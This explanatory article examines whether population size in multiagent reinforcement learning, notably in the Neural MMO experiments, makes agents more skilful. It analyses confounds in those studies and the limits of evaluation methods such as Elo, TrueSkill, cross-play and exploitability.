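# Population size as competitive pressure in multiagent reinforcement learning: does scale produce more skilful agents?

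## What population size, competitive pressure and skill mean

In multiagent reinforcement learning, several computer-controlled agents learn by trial and error in the same environment, so what works for one depends on what the others do. Applications include board games, video games and warehouse robots. A recurring question in the field is whether agents that learn among many competitors become more skilful than agents that learn among few.

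The question became prominent in 2019 with Neural MMO, a simulated world that imitates massively multiplayer online games. Its agents forage for food and water and fight one another. OpenAI, which released it, reported that agents trained in larger settings consistently outperformed agents trained in smaller ones when its researchers put both into one world. If that holds generally, a designer can get better agents by adding more of them, without inventing harder tasks. But "larger" can refer to at least four different quantities, and the case for scale differs for each.

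### How an agent learns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent, which makes decisions, and the environment it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then changes and produces the next observation. Each step also yields a reward, which is a single number, and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most total reward.

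In the first version of Neural MMO, an agent observes a square patch of the map around it, including the health and supplies of any agents there. On each tick (one step of simulated time), it chooses one movement and one attack. It receives a reward of 1 for every tick it stays alive and no other reward.

The reward that an agent collects from some moment onward is its return. In Neural MMO, the plain return is just the length of the agent's remaining life. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which makes the return

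r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent that lives for 100 ticks gets a discounted return of about 63, and one that never dies would get 100. Survival over the next few hundred ticks therefore counts for far more than survival after that.

The policy is usually a neural network, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) fix how likely each action is. Policy gradient training changes those weights directly. The agent acts for a while, the algorithm records each action and the return that followed, and it then shifts the weights in proportion to

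(u − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here u is the return that followed action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The baseline b estimates the return the policy normally gets from that state. Suppose the baseline for a hungry agent beside a forest tile is 40, and the agent steps onto the tile and then gets a return of 55. The difference is +15, so the update makes that step more likely next time. If the return had been 30, the update would have made the step less likely. OpenAI trained its Neural MMO agents this way, using a small network and no refinements other than the baseline and discounting.

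Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the policy gradient formula holds only for experience generated by the current policy, so old games are no use for further updates. The algorithm needs a constant supply of new games, which is part of the appeal of shared weights, where one network controls many agents and learns from what happens to all of them. If 128 agents share a network, a single policy gets 128 streams of experience, and the network is no bigger than it would be for one agent. The agents can still behave differently because each sees a different part of the map.

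Self-play means training a policy against current or past copies of itself. Albrecht and colleagues point out that researchers also use the term more loosely, for agents that train separate networks with the same learning algorithm. If all the agents in a world share one network, they are training by self-play in the strict sense, no matter how many of them there are.

### Why other learners change the task

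An agent that learns alone faces fixed rules, but when a second agent learns beside it, the rules appear to change. For example, a forest tile may have one helping of food left, which an agent gets only if its rival does not go there too. If the rival goes to the tile 20% of the time, the agent's trip succeeds 80% of the time. If further training raises the rival's figure to 90%, the trip succeeds only 10% of the time. Going to the tile was a good decision and is now a bad one, although the map and the first agent's policy have not changed.

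Albrecht and colleagues express this by folding the other agents' policies into the environment as agent i experiences it:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) ∝ Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The left side is the probability, from agent i's point of view, that action aᵢ leads from state s to state s′. On the right, T is the true rule of the game, which depends on everyone's actions. The sum runs over every combination of the other agents' actions (a₋ᵢ), weighting each by the probability that their policies πⱼ choose it. T never changes, but the πⱼ change whenever the other agents learn, so the left side changes too. This is called non-stationarity, and because of it standard single-agent algorithms lose their convergence guarantees (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025).

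There is reason to expect that adding agents will make learning harder. Albrecht and colleagues list many-agent settings among the challenges of the field because the other agents must adapt to each additional learner as it changes. It also becomes harder to work out whose action caused a given reward. Those who expect scale to help also point to the way the other learners keep changing, but they argue that rivals that keep improving keep setting new problems. Researchers call such a sequence of ever harder challenges, which learning agents create for one another, an autocurriculum.

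### Four quantities behind one phrase

Most literally, "population size" means the number of concurrent agents, those alive in one copy of the world at the same time. Experimenters usually cap this number, and it can drop below the cap as agents die. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later version of the environment that simulates 128 agents on each map, a large number by academic standards.

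Elsewhere the phrase means the number of distinct policies, or separately trained sets of weights. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses it for the number of partners, from 4 to 128, that an agent trains with for a cooperative game. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), a population of size 1 is self-play, and the largest population, in a capture-the-flag game, has 16 policies. None of these figures gives the number of agents in the world at once. OpenAI's account of Neural MMO contains both usages. "Population size" there refers to the number of concurrent agents, but "a population" is a group of agents that share weights, so increasing the population size is different from increasing the number of populations.

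Density is the number of concurrent agents per unit of map or of resources, and it does not necessarily rise with the number of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026), which studies how to route many agents across a grid without collisions, compares methods including one trained with 400 agents on a map with 819 free cells and another trained with 600 agents on a map with 3,221. The second method used 50% more agents, but they filled 19% of the free cells, compared with 49% for the first. Some experimenters keep density nearly constant. In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grid grows from 14 × 14 cells for 4 agents to 80 × 80 for 128 agents, which is about 50 cells per agent in both cases.

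Population size can also mean the total number of agents across parallel worlds. OpenAI ran up to 100 copies of Neural MMO at a time with 128 concurrent agents in each, for a total of up to 12,800 agents. Extra copies speed up the collection of experience without making any world more crowded, so each agent still shared its world with at most 127 others.

A made-up example shows how far the four can come apart. Start with 128 agents on a map of 80 × 80 tiles, all driven by one policy, and alter the set-up in a different way each time:

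| Set-up | Concurrent agents | Distinct policies | Tiles per agent | Agents in all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 128 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| Eight policies in place of one | 128 | 8 | 50 | 128 |
| Map four times the area | 128 | 1 | 200 | 128 |
| Twice the agents, twice the area | 256 | 1 | 50 | 256 |
| One hundred copies of the world | 128 | 1 | 50 | 12,800 |

Increasing the number of policies from one to eight in a world of 128 agents changes the variety of opponents and can also change how much practice each policy gets. With one policy, all 127 of an agent's rivals are copies of itself, so they learn to use against it whatever it learns to use against them. With eight policies of 16 agents each, an agent meets 15 copies of itself and 112 agents that run on other networks and may have developed other habits. The number of agents in the world stays the same, but each policy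 learns from 16 agents instead of 128, so it gets an eighth of the experience unless the experimenter runs training eight times as long.

### Pressure, persistence, skill and robustness

Competitive pressure is the return an agent loses because of other agents. In principle it is easy to measure by running a frozen policy in an empty world and then in a crowded one, and comparing the returns. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2018) builds this pressure into training by letting the size of each subpopulation follow its success, so that a group gains members when its average return rises. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. The method is meant to use the pressure from these changing numbers to push agents into behaviour they would not otherwise find.

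Persistence means the world does not reset between episodes (an episode is one run from a starting state to an end). Agents enter a world that already has others in it and inherit whatever earlier agents left behind, such as stripped forest. OpenAI listed both persistence and scale as design goals for Neural MMO.

Skill is the ability to earn a high return in a specified setting. If the setting includes rivals, they must be specified too, because an agent that survives 200 ticks among beginners may survive only 50 among experts without having become any worse. Researchers therefore judge skill through tournaments and ratings, or through exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained specifically to beat a policy can win against it. A robust policy is one that still does well among agents from training runs other than its own.

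### The argument in three premises

The argument for scale holds only if adding agents puts each one under more pressure, that pressure leads agents to learn skills, and those skills hold up against agents they never met in training.

Adding agents to a fixed map with a fixed food supply almost necessarily increases competitive pressure. In Neural MMO, forest tiles hold a limited amount of food that regrows slowly, so each extra forager leaves less for the others. Water tiles never run out, so crowding at a lake doesn't reduce anyone's supply, though it may lead to fights. If the map and its resources grow in proportion to the number of agents, pressure may not rise at all. Competitive pressure therefore depends on density and scarcity, and population size is only a proxy for them.

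Whether agents learn from competitive pressure depends on u − b, the difference between return and baseline in the policy gradient formula. If crowding halves every agent's life whatever it does, returns fall, the baseline soon falls with them, and the agents learn nothing because no action has become better relative to the others. Agents can learn from crowding only where it widens the gap between good and bad choices, as when an agent that wanders off finds untouched forest and one that stays put starves. Rivals that learn can do more than deplete the food. Albrecht and colleagues describe how agents in competitive games learn to exploit one another's weaknesses and then to remove their own. But non-stationarity, which makes learning harder, also grows with the number of learners. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

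The premise that agents meet strangers is the hardest to satisfy by adding agents alone. When all agents share weights, an agent may fight thousands of battles against only itself, and habits that work well there could fail against an opponent with a different style. Albrecht and colleagues argue for training against diverse opponents because this can reduce a policy's overfitting to itself. On that reasoning, robustness depends on how many distinct policies there are and how much they differ, and a hundred more copies of the same policy add little.

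Larger populations could also produce more skilful agents for reasons other than competitive pressure. When agents share weights, 128 living agents produce eight times as much experience per tick as 16 do. If agents from the larger world then win a tournament, the cause may be competitive pressure or simply the extra experience.

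## The Neural MMO experiments

The result that OpenAI announced in 2019 comes from *Neural MMO* (2019), by Joseph Suarez, Yilun Du, Phillip Isola and Igor Mordatch. Their evidence was maps of where agents went and a tournament between agents from worlds of different sizes. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021), by Suarez, Du and colleagues, varied the number of agents again. Its design fixed the main flaw of the 2019 one but dropped the tournament. The paper also reports a case in which agents from the larger world did worse.

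### The 2019 world

The world is a randomly generated grid of tiles. Agents can walk on grass and forest but not on water or stone. They enter at random points along the edge of the map. They need food and water to stay healthy, and they die if their health reaches zero. Stepping onto a forest tile restores some food, and standing beside water restores some water. Once a forest tile has been stripped, it has a 2.5% chance per tick of growing back, so it stays bare for about 40 ticks on average.

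Agents can also attack one another in three styles, melee, range and mage, each of which does a set amount of damage at a set distance. The researchers deliberately made melee too strong to check whether agents would adapt. The agents learned to keep their distance, because whoever struck first won. In the tournament runs, agents chose only the style of attack, and the environment targeted the agent with the lowest health. The researchers let agents choose their own targets only in preliminary runs.

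Agents are rewarded only for surviving, at 1 per tick, so they learn to find food, fight and explore only as far as doing so helps them live longer.

Each world gains one agent per tick until it reaches its cap, so its population also depends on how long agents live. If they live for 50 ticks on average, the population levels off at about 50, where deaths match arrivals, and neither a cap of 64 nor a cap of 128 has any effect. A world can stay full at 128 only if its agents live for at least 128 ticks on average. Early in training, when agents starve quickly, worlds with quite different caps may therefore be about equally crowded.

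Every experiment ran 100 worlds at once, and each new agent received a policy drawn at random from those in training. The worlds did not reset. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) still described a world that never resets during training. Later that year, the workshop paper *Neural MMO* (Suarez and Isola, 2020) reported that worlds ran for hours in tests, but that a lack of hardware forced the researchers to switch to new random maps periodically during training.

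### The merged tournament

For the main experiment, the researchers trained four groups of agents, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 distinct policies. The human players of an online game are all different people, so a faithful copy would give every agent its own network. But the experience needed for training grows with the number of networks, and the researchers compromised by letting up to 16 agents share one. That decision tied the cap to the number of policies:

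| Distinct policies | Cap | Agents per policy in a full world | Average share of rivals on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0% |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 75% |
| 8 | 128 | 16 | 87.5% |

Each policy trained on the same number of lifetimes, so the largest group used eight times as many in total as the smallest.

Lifetimes from training could not be used to compare the groups, because each group had faced different rivals. The researchers instead borrowed a practice from online game companies, which sometimes close a server and move its players to another. They put agents from two groups into one world, set a population cap for the test and measured lifetimes. Agents trained in the larger setting did better at every test cap they tried.

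The researchers also checked that a merged tournament can detect a difference in skill where one is sure to exist. They trained some groups with combat switched on and others with foraging only, then put them together in a world that allowed combat. Every group that had learned to fight easily beat every group that had not.

The main result is hard to interpret because, as the table shows, the cap and the number of policies both rose eightfold between the smallest group and the largest. Having more rivals may have forced the larger groups to forage better, or more varied rivals may have made their policies more robust. The tournament result fits both explanations equally well.

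The tournament could have separated the effects of crowd size and policy variety by including two more groups, one of 128 agents that all share one policy and one of 16 agents split among eight policies. Crowd size would explain the skill of the tournament's largest group if the first of these did as well, and policy variety would explain it if the second did.

The merging may also have favoured the larger group. If the tournament kept the training rule that draws each new agent's policy at random from the list, then merging the one-policy group with the eight-policy group would give eight in nine new agents a policy from the larger group. Those agents would live mostly among policies they had trained with, while agents using the lone policy would live mostly among unfamiliar ones. The researchers describe the procedure as concatenating the two player bases, which is consistent with this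 reading but doesn't confirm it.

The 2019 paper describes four training experiments, one per setting. It mentions no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers that make runs differ). Its text reports that the larger groups won, but not by how many ticks. Chance is still a weak explanation, because if size made no difference, four groups would finish in exact order of size only once in 24 tries. The larger groups also won even though each of their policies learned from a smaller share of every training batch. The trend across the four settings is therefore probably real, but there is little evidence for any single step, such as the one from 64 agents to 128.

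### Did the caps stay fixed?

It is unclear what the caps were during training. In their technical details, the researchers write that they drew each world's cap uniformly between 1 and a constant C, but in their account of the tournament they give the cap as 16 times the number of policies. Suarez reprints both passages unchanged in a 2024 doctoral thesis. OpenAI's announcement describes 128 concurrent agents in each of 100 servers, which fits a fixed cap better. Suarez and colleagues have published a branch of their code with the 2019 version of the environment, which may be the best place to settle the question.

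The choice between the two procedures matters because it changes the worlds the agents train in. If the researchers did draw the caps at random, with C equal to 16 for the smallest group and 128 for the largest, the smallest group would never have seen a world with more than 16 agents. The largest group would have trained in worlds ranging from nearly empty to very crowded, with an average cap of 64.5. About one in eight of its worlds would have had a cap of 16 or less, but those worlds would have supplied under 2% of its agents if all the worlds were full.

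In that case the larger groups had practised at every level of crowding their opponents had, and at many others. Their wins across a range of test caps would then be partly due to broader practice, whatever fiercer competition had added. If the caps were fixed, the wins at low test caps are more impressive, because agents used to a crowd would have won in conditions they had seldom met. The researchers do write that policies trained in small settings were brittle even against a similar number of agents, which is some evidence that the small groups did not lose only because the test world was fuller than the one they knew.

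### Coverage and niches

The researchers also changed the cap and the number of policies one at a time. They used a single fixed map because random maps encourage exploration by themselves, which would have blurred the comparison. In these experiments they recorded which tiles agents visited instead of holding tournaments.

Agents covered more of the map as the number of concurrent agents rose. The researchers argue that agents explore only because others are in their way. The untouched forest farther in is worth the trip only once others are eating the food near the edge.

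But this effect was much subtler on random maps, where groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents all explored well. The tournaments appear to have used random maps, so better coverage is unlikely to explain who won. The researchers similarly thought that covering the map is probably easier in this environment than developing a robust policy.

Results from one fixed map also call for caution because some of what agents learn there is specific to that map. In 2021, Suarez and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of maps and then tested them on maps they had not seen. Agents trained on a single map lived 66 ticks on average during training and 53 on the new maps. Agents trained on 32 maps averaged about 62 ticks both in training and on the new maps.

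The 2019 researchers did find more direct signs that agents react to one another. They placed an agent in the middle of a patch of map, put a second agent on each visible tile in turn, and recorded the network's estimate of how long the first agent would live. After only a few minutes of training, the estimates formed a bull's-eye, with lower values when the second agent was close. Agents that trained with combat later learned to value particular distances and angles of approach. The agents had clearly learned that neighbours matter, but the test does not compare agents from crowded worlds with agents from emptier ones.

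Adding policies had a different effect. Agents that shared one policy tended to push along a single deep path into the map. With eight policies, agents followed many shallower paths, and those sharing a policy kept largely to their own region. The researchers call this niche formation. They argue that an agent cannot outdo its own copies, so agents with the same policy look for a region with enough food for all of them.

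This explanation may be right, but the learning rule rewards each agent only for its own survival, not for leaving food to its copies. Some separation could also arise without competition, because each network starts from different random weights and may settle on a different route. Training eight policies in eight separate worlds and laying their paths over one map would show how much. If the paths were as far apart as they are in a shared world, competition would explain little of the separation. The published comparison varies only the number of policies that share a world.

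Occupying a niche is also different from being skilful. A policy that knows one corner of the map well may do worse elsewhere than a single policy that has learned to travel far. The one-policy agents explored more deeply. The researchers add that the regions are clearly separated only when contact with other agents is bad for both sides. The regions were noisier in combat settings where agents sometimes benefited from fighting.

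The 2020 version 1.3 paper presents both findings again and adds a run with 32 policies, but doesn't repeat the tournament. With 32 policies, all the available exploration strategies were filled, so separation did not increase without limit. Suarez and colleagues made these maps with the 2019 version of the environment, so the maps extend the original experiment and do not replicate it independently.

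### The 2021 repeat with one policy

By 2021, Neural MMO had skill levels that rise with practice, computer-controlled characters that agents could fight, and armour to win from them. The reward had changed too. An agent now received −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. With discounting, this is the same goal in another form. For an agent that dies n ticks from now, the returns are

old reward: (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)  new reward: −γⁿ

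Both rise with n, and one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. For the same discount factor γ, any two policies rank the same way under both.

To study the number of agents, Suarez and colleagues switched off combat and the computer-controlled characters and kept only foraging and skill levels. They trained agents for one day with a cap of 4, for one day with a cap of 32 and for one day with a cap of 256. Their agents shared a single network, so the cap rose 64-fold while the number of policies stayed at one. That removes the ambiguity of the 2019 tournament. The averages were:

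| Cap in training | Lifetime (ticks) | Distance from starting point (tiles) | Foraging skill level | Achievement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 | 19.9 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 | 21.6 | 3.3 |

Each eightfold rise in the cap on concurrent agents lengthened agents' lives by a factor of about 1.6, with no sign of levelling off. Agents trained with a cap of 4 stayed near where they entered and ate what they found there, and their learning was unstable. Agents trained with larger caps learned to forage across the whole map. This is the best evidence from Neural MMO that the number of concurrent agents can change what agents learn even without a variety of opponents.

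The four columns are not fully independent. An agent that lives longer has more time to walk and practise foraging, so distance and skill level would tend to rise with lifetime even if agents used each tick no better than before. The skill scale also starts well above zero. In another test from the same paper, a scripted bot that wandered at random lived 29 ticks on average and still finished with a foraging level of 11.5. The paper gives a single average for each cap, with no measure of variation between runs. This is a particular problem for the cap of 4, where training was unstable.

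How to interpret the lifetimes also depends on how crowded the test world was, but Suarez and colleagues do not state the test cap. The agents trained with a cap of 4 seem to have faced many more rivals in the test than in training, because Suarez and colleagues cite these lifetimes as proof that raising the test cap for agents from small settings leads to "overcrowding and starvation". If so, the lifetimes show that these agents couldn't cope with a crowd, but not whether they were worse foragers in a world of four. Testing the cap-256 agents in such a world would have helped to answer that. If each group was instead tested at its own training cap, the agents from the largest setting lived longest in the most crowded world.

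The 2021 test also placed each policy in a world full of its own copies rather than in a tournament. Suarez and colleagues warn in the same paper that results against clones are "not indicative of overall policy quality". In a foraging world, copies that all stay near the edge soon eat it bare and all suffer, while copies that spread out leave food for one another. The lifetimes thus measure how well a policy does among its own copies, and a policy that spreads out would score well even if it did poorly against aggressive agents with a different policy.

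The 2019 experiment put agents from different settings into one world, but it changed two variables at once. The 2021 experiment changed only the population cap and never had the groups compete in the same world. The missing test is a merged tournament between single policies trained at different caps on the same amount of experience.

### When the larger world did worse

Suarez and colleagues also trained agents in two standard configurations with all the game systems switched on. The small one has maps of 128 × 128 tiles and a cap of 256. The large one has maps of 1,024 × 1,024 tiles and a cap of 1,024. They then tested each policy in both, again among its own copies:

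| Trained on | Tested on | Lifetime (ticks) | Distance from starting point (tiles) | Foraging skill level | Kills per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maps | Small maps | 52 | 5.1 | 13.6 | 1.00 |
| Large maps | Small maps | 35 | 2.9 | 12.7 | 1.01 |
| Large maps | Large maps | 57 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 0.96 |
| Small maps | Large maps | 73 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 0.88 |

Agents trained on small maps lived longer than agents trained on large maps, whichever size they were tested on. On large maps they survived for 73 ticks, compared with 57 for the agents trained there, and they also travelled farther and foraged better. Suarez and colleagues call this surprising. If a higher population cap always produced better agents, the policy trained with up to 1,024 agents should have performed better at least on large maps.

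This result does not necessarily refute the idea that larger populations produce more skilful agents, because the large world had more agents but was less crowded. At their caps, the small maps have 64 tiles per agent and the large maps have 1,024, so density fell by a factor of 16 while the cap rose by a factor of 4. The difference agents experienced was probably smaller, because they enter at the edge of the map and most never get far. The edge of a large map is eight times as long, which gives each agent about twice as much of it when the world is full. If pressure depends on density, as the food supply suggests, the large-map agents trained under less pressure than the small-map agents, so their poor performance is unsurprising.

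Training also differed in episode length, which was 8,192 ticks on large maps and 1,024 on small ones, and in batch length, which was 512 environment steps on large maps and 8,192 on small ones. Learning was less stable on large maps, and the policy got worse as training continued. Some agents learned to go several hundred tiles inland, farther than a small map allows, but the average agent died 3.3 tiles from where it started. These results seem to reflect a failure to train well at that size more than the effect of a large population on skill.

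The kill counts are another reason to be cautious about the lifetimes. In all four tests, agents killed about one other agent each on average, so nearly all deaths must have been caused by other agents rather than hunger. Copies of a policy could therefore live longer simply because they were less aggressive. The small-map agents had the fewest kills, 0.88 each, in the test where they lived longest. They also travelled farther and reached a higher foraging level, which suggests that they were better at finding food too, though living longer would raise both figures to some extent.

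The gap between 57 and 73 ticks is a difference between two weak agents, since both policies fell far short of the best that the large world allows. A scripted bot that only looked for food and water lived 3,224 ticks there among copies of itself, and one that also fought lived 426.

Better training could also raise skill a great deal without changing the size of the world. Suarez and colleagues rated agents in tournaments against scripted opponents, on a scale where the scripted fighter has 1,500 points and a 100-point lead means winning 95% of the time. The small-map agent that fought scored 1,150. After the researchers made the training infrastructure more stable, a similar agent scored 1,600. Differences between settings are therefore hard to attribute to population size unless training was equally stable in all of them.

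The 2019 researchers limited their own argument for scale. They called competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", meaning that more rivals will produce richer behaviour only in an environment that offers something to learn. In the doctoral thesis *Neural MMO*, Suarez (2024) stands by the early work, but the preface to the 2019 chapter states the finding more modestly, as multiagent learning sometimes giving better results than a corresponding single-agent environment. This comparison between many agents and one is easier to support than a claim that 128 agents are better than 64.

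Suarez writes that the finding was a major reason to keep scaling the environment to more agents. The 2020 work included software meant to spread one large world across many processors, as commercial games do. The thesis lists this among the project's red herrings because reinforcement learning was not ready for worlds of that size. It recommends running one world on each processor core in most cases. The speed it reports for the finished environment is for a world of 128 agents, the same as the largest cap in the 2019 tournament.

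## Measuring skill when results depend on the other agents

When Suarez and colleagues compared small-map and large-map agents in 2021, they tested each policy in a world full of its own copies. Their two scripted bots show how misleading this kind of test can be. The fighting bot can do everything the foraging bot can, using the same code to find food and water, and it can also estimate the strength of nearby agents, attack weaker ones and flee from stronger ones.

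On small maps, the foraging bots lived 252 ticks on average and the fighting bots lived 77. The fighting bots also travelled less than half as far and reached a lower foraging level. They did worse because their neighbours were fighting bots too. In tournaments that put different bots into one world, the fighting bot did better, with 1,500 points on the tournament scale to the foraging bot's 900.

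The same thing can happen within a single training run. Lifetimes on small maps rose while agents learned to forage, then fell as they learned to fight, because every agent now had more dangerous neighbours. An experimenter judging by average reward might conclude that training was making the agents worse, and keep the earlier ones, which could not defend themselves. To reduce this problem, Suarez and colleagues tracked several quantities. For example, the armour that agents won from computer-controlled characters kept increasing while lifetimes fell. But tracking several quantities helps only if the experimenter knows which ones indicate skill.

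### Choosing the other agents

Self-contained evaluation means testing a policy among its own copies. Suarez and colleagues recommend it for studying how large groups of agents behave together, but prefer tournaments for comparing algorithms.

Cross-play tests a policy with partners or opponents from other training runs. The results from several runs form a grid with a row for each policy and a column for each set of partners or opponents. The diagonal contains each policy's results with copies of itself. A policy that scores well there and badly everywhere else has learned habits that work only with those copies.

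A merged tournament is a form of cross-play. It shows which group does better in one mixture and at one cap. Changing the mixture's proportions or adding a third group could change the ranking.

Scripted reference opponents never change, so experimenters can use them to compare policies trained years apart. But these opponents test only the skills needed to beat them. Once several policies win every match, experimenters can no longer rank them by win rate, and a developer who knows the bots can design a policy to exploit their particular mistakes.

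Held-out opponents are policies that the developer never trained against and, ideally, has never seen. Held-out scenarios apply the same idea to maps, tasks or numbers of agents. These tests come closest to checking whether skills work against unfamiliar opponents, but the result depends on which opponents the tester picks. Ten held-out policies from the same training method may share the same blind spots.

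### Elo and TrueSkill

Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess that turns the results of many matches into one number per player. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Suppose A has 1,700 points and B has 1,500. The exponent is −0.5, and 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.32, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.32, or 76%. After each match, the system moves points from the loser to the winner, and it moves more of them when the result is a surprise. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the update as

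a ← a + η(S − P)

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and η is usually 16 or 32. With η = 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and loses about 24 for losing. If A really does win 76% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out and the rating stays put.

Only the gap between two ratings affects the predicted result, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating leaves the predictions unchanged. A rating therefore needs an anchor before anyone can compare it across experiments. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) fixes perfect play at zero, which is possible for small boards because a program can play them perfectly. Neural MMO uses its scripted fighting bot as the anchor. The size of a point also differs between systems. A 95% chance of winning takes a lead of about 510 points on the Elo scale but 100 on the Neural MMO scale.

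Elo's formula covers matches between two players. Neural MMO's organisers use TrueSkill, a related system that can rate many players from a single match. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) explains that TrueSkill uses the whole finishing order, so a policy can gain points without coming first.

Unlike average scores, ratings also correct for the strength of the opponents. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes two models. Model A scores high against weak opponents and low against strong ones, while model B scores above average against all of them. Their average scores may be close, even though B is more robust.

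However, rating each player with a single number requires a strong assumption. Under Elo's formula, if A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1. Real games need not work this way. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), Elo can rank players in the wrong order even in a game without cycles. Its errors can be much larger when strategies are cyclic.

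### One policy, three ratings

Suppose there are three fixed policies named after the moves in rock-paper-scissors. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock, each in 90% of matches. A policy wins half its matches against a copy of itself. Every player meets every other player equally often.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle where the formula gives each player as many wins as it really gets. If the average rating in each pool is 1,500, this condition gives the following ratings:

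| Pool of players | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| One Rock, one Paper, four Scissors | 1,656 | 1,344 | 1,500 |
| One Rock, four Papers, one Scissors | 1,344 | 1,500 | 1,656 |

Rock plays the same way in all three pools, but its rating varies by 312 points. Its rating is highest in the pool with four Scissors because it wins 3.7 of its five matches there on average. In that pool, the rating formula gives Rock an 86% chance of beating Paper, but its real chance is 10%.

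Balduzzi and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate an agent's rating by adding copies of an agent it beats. The schedule of matches can also inflate a rating, even without copies. Suppose there is one player of each kind, and Rock and Paper each play only against Scissors. Rock's rating settles 382 points above that of Scissors and Paper's settles 382 points below, so Rock is rated 763 points above Paper, which beats it nine times in ten.

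Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the true chances of winning do not fit Elo's formula, there are two schedules that lead to different final ratings. Each schedule still has exactly one set of final ratings, so the ratings settle and the problem is not visible in them.

This also happens with real agents. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

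Their remedy, Nash averaging, scores each agent against a weighted mix of opponents. The weights come from the equilibrium of a game in which two sides each choose an agent to enter. Extra copies of an agent share the original's weight, so adding three more Scissors would change nothing. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the weights can fall on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available.

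In a merged world, the proportion of agents from each group affects the results in the same way as the number of Scissors. A tournament could avoid this by giving each group the same number of places, then repeating the test with other proportions.

### Exploitability

To measure exploitability, the experimenter freezes the policy and trains a single opponent (the attacker) against it, so the result does not depend on a pool of opponents. An attacker facing Rock would learn to play like Paper and win 90% of its matches, 40 percentage points more than in an even match. That figure is the same in all three pools.

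A policy that acts as Rock, Paper or Scissors at random, each a third of the time, breaks even against all three and any mixture of them, so none of them can exploit it. But if it joined the pool with four Scissors, Elo would still rate it below Rock, which earns more points by beating Scissors.

In practice, a trained attacker gives only a lower limit on exploitability, because it may miss a weakness that it would find with longer training. A fair comparison of two policies therefore requires attackers trained with the same method and amount of experience.

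The right measure is also less obvious in a world of 128 agents. An attacker could try to outlive the frozen agents or to shorten their lives, and it could act alone or in a group. A simple test would put a single attacker among 127 copies of the frozen policy and record how much longer it lives than they do. A large gap would mean that the copies share a habit that the attacker can exploit. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 experiment on Neural MMO included such a test.

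### What a merged tournament proves

In the 2019 tournaments, agents trained in larger settings outlived agents trained in smaller ones at every test cap. This shows that they were better in those merged worlds, but not why the others lost.

An agent that trained with at most 15 others may lose in a test world with 127 because it forages badly, or because it has never been in such a crowded world. For instance, the forest near the edge may already be bare, and the network's inputs may also be unfamiliar. In *Neural MMO*, the network summarises the agents in view by taking the largest value of each feature across all of them. The summary has the same length for two neighbours as for twenty, but with twenty it can contain combinations of values that were rare in training.

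The distinction matters because an agent might adapt quickly to a crowd. If a little practice at the new density would close the performance gap, the tournament mainly shows that agents do best in conditions like those they trained in.

Agents that do well alone can fail when they share an environment with others, even unskilled ones. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, tested simple agents in nine-cell worlds where a random agent alone scores 0 on average. After 10,000 steps alone, each of three learning algorithms came close to the score of a simple scripted agent, which was slightly above 0.5. When six agents shared the world, the learners did no better than the random agent. They still scored below 0.02 when they shared it only with one another and the random agent.

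Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of situations a learner can observe, which multiplies with each extra agent. Their learners kept a separate table entry for each situation and were still learning during the test, and agents in the same cell had to share its reward. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about trained neural networks, which can generalise between similar situations. But the drop does show that a low score in a crowded world doesn't prove the opponents are strong.

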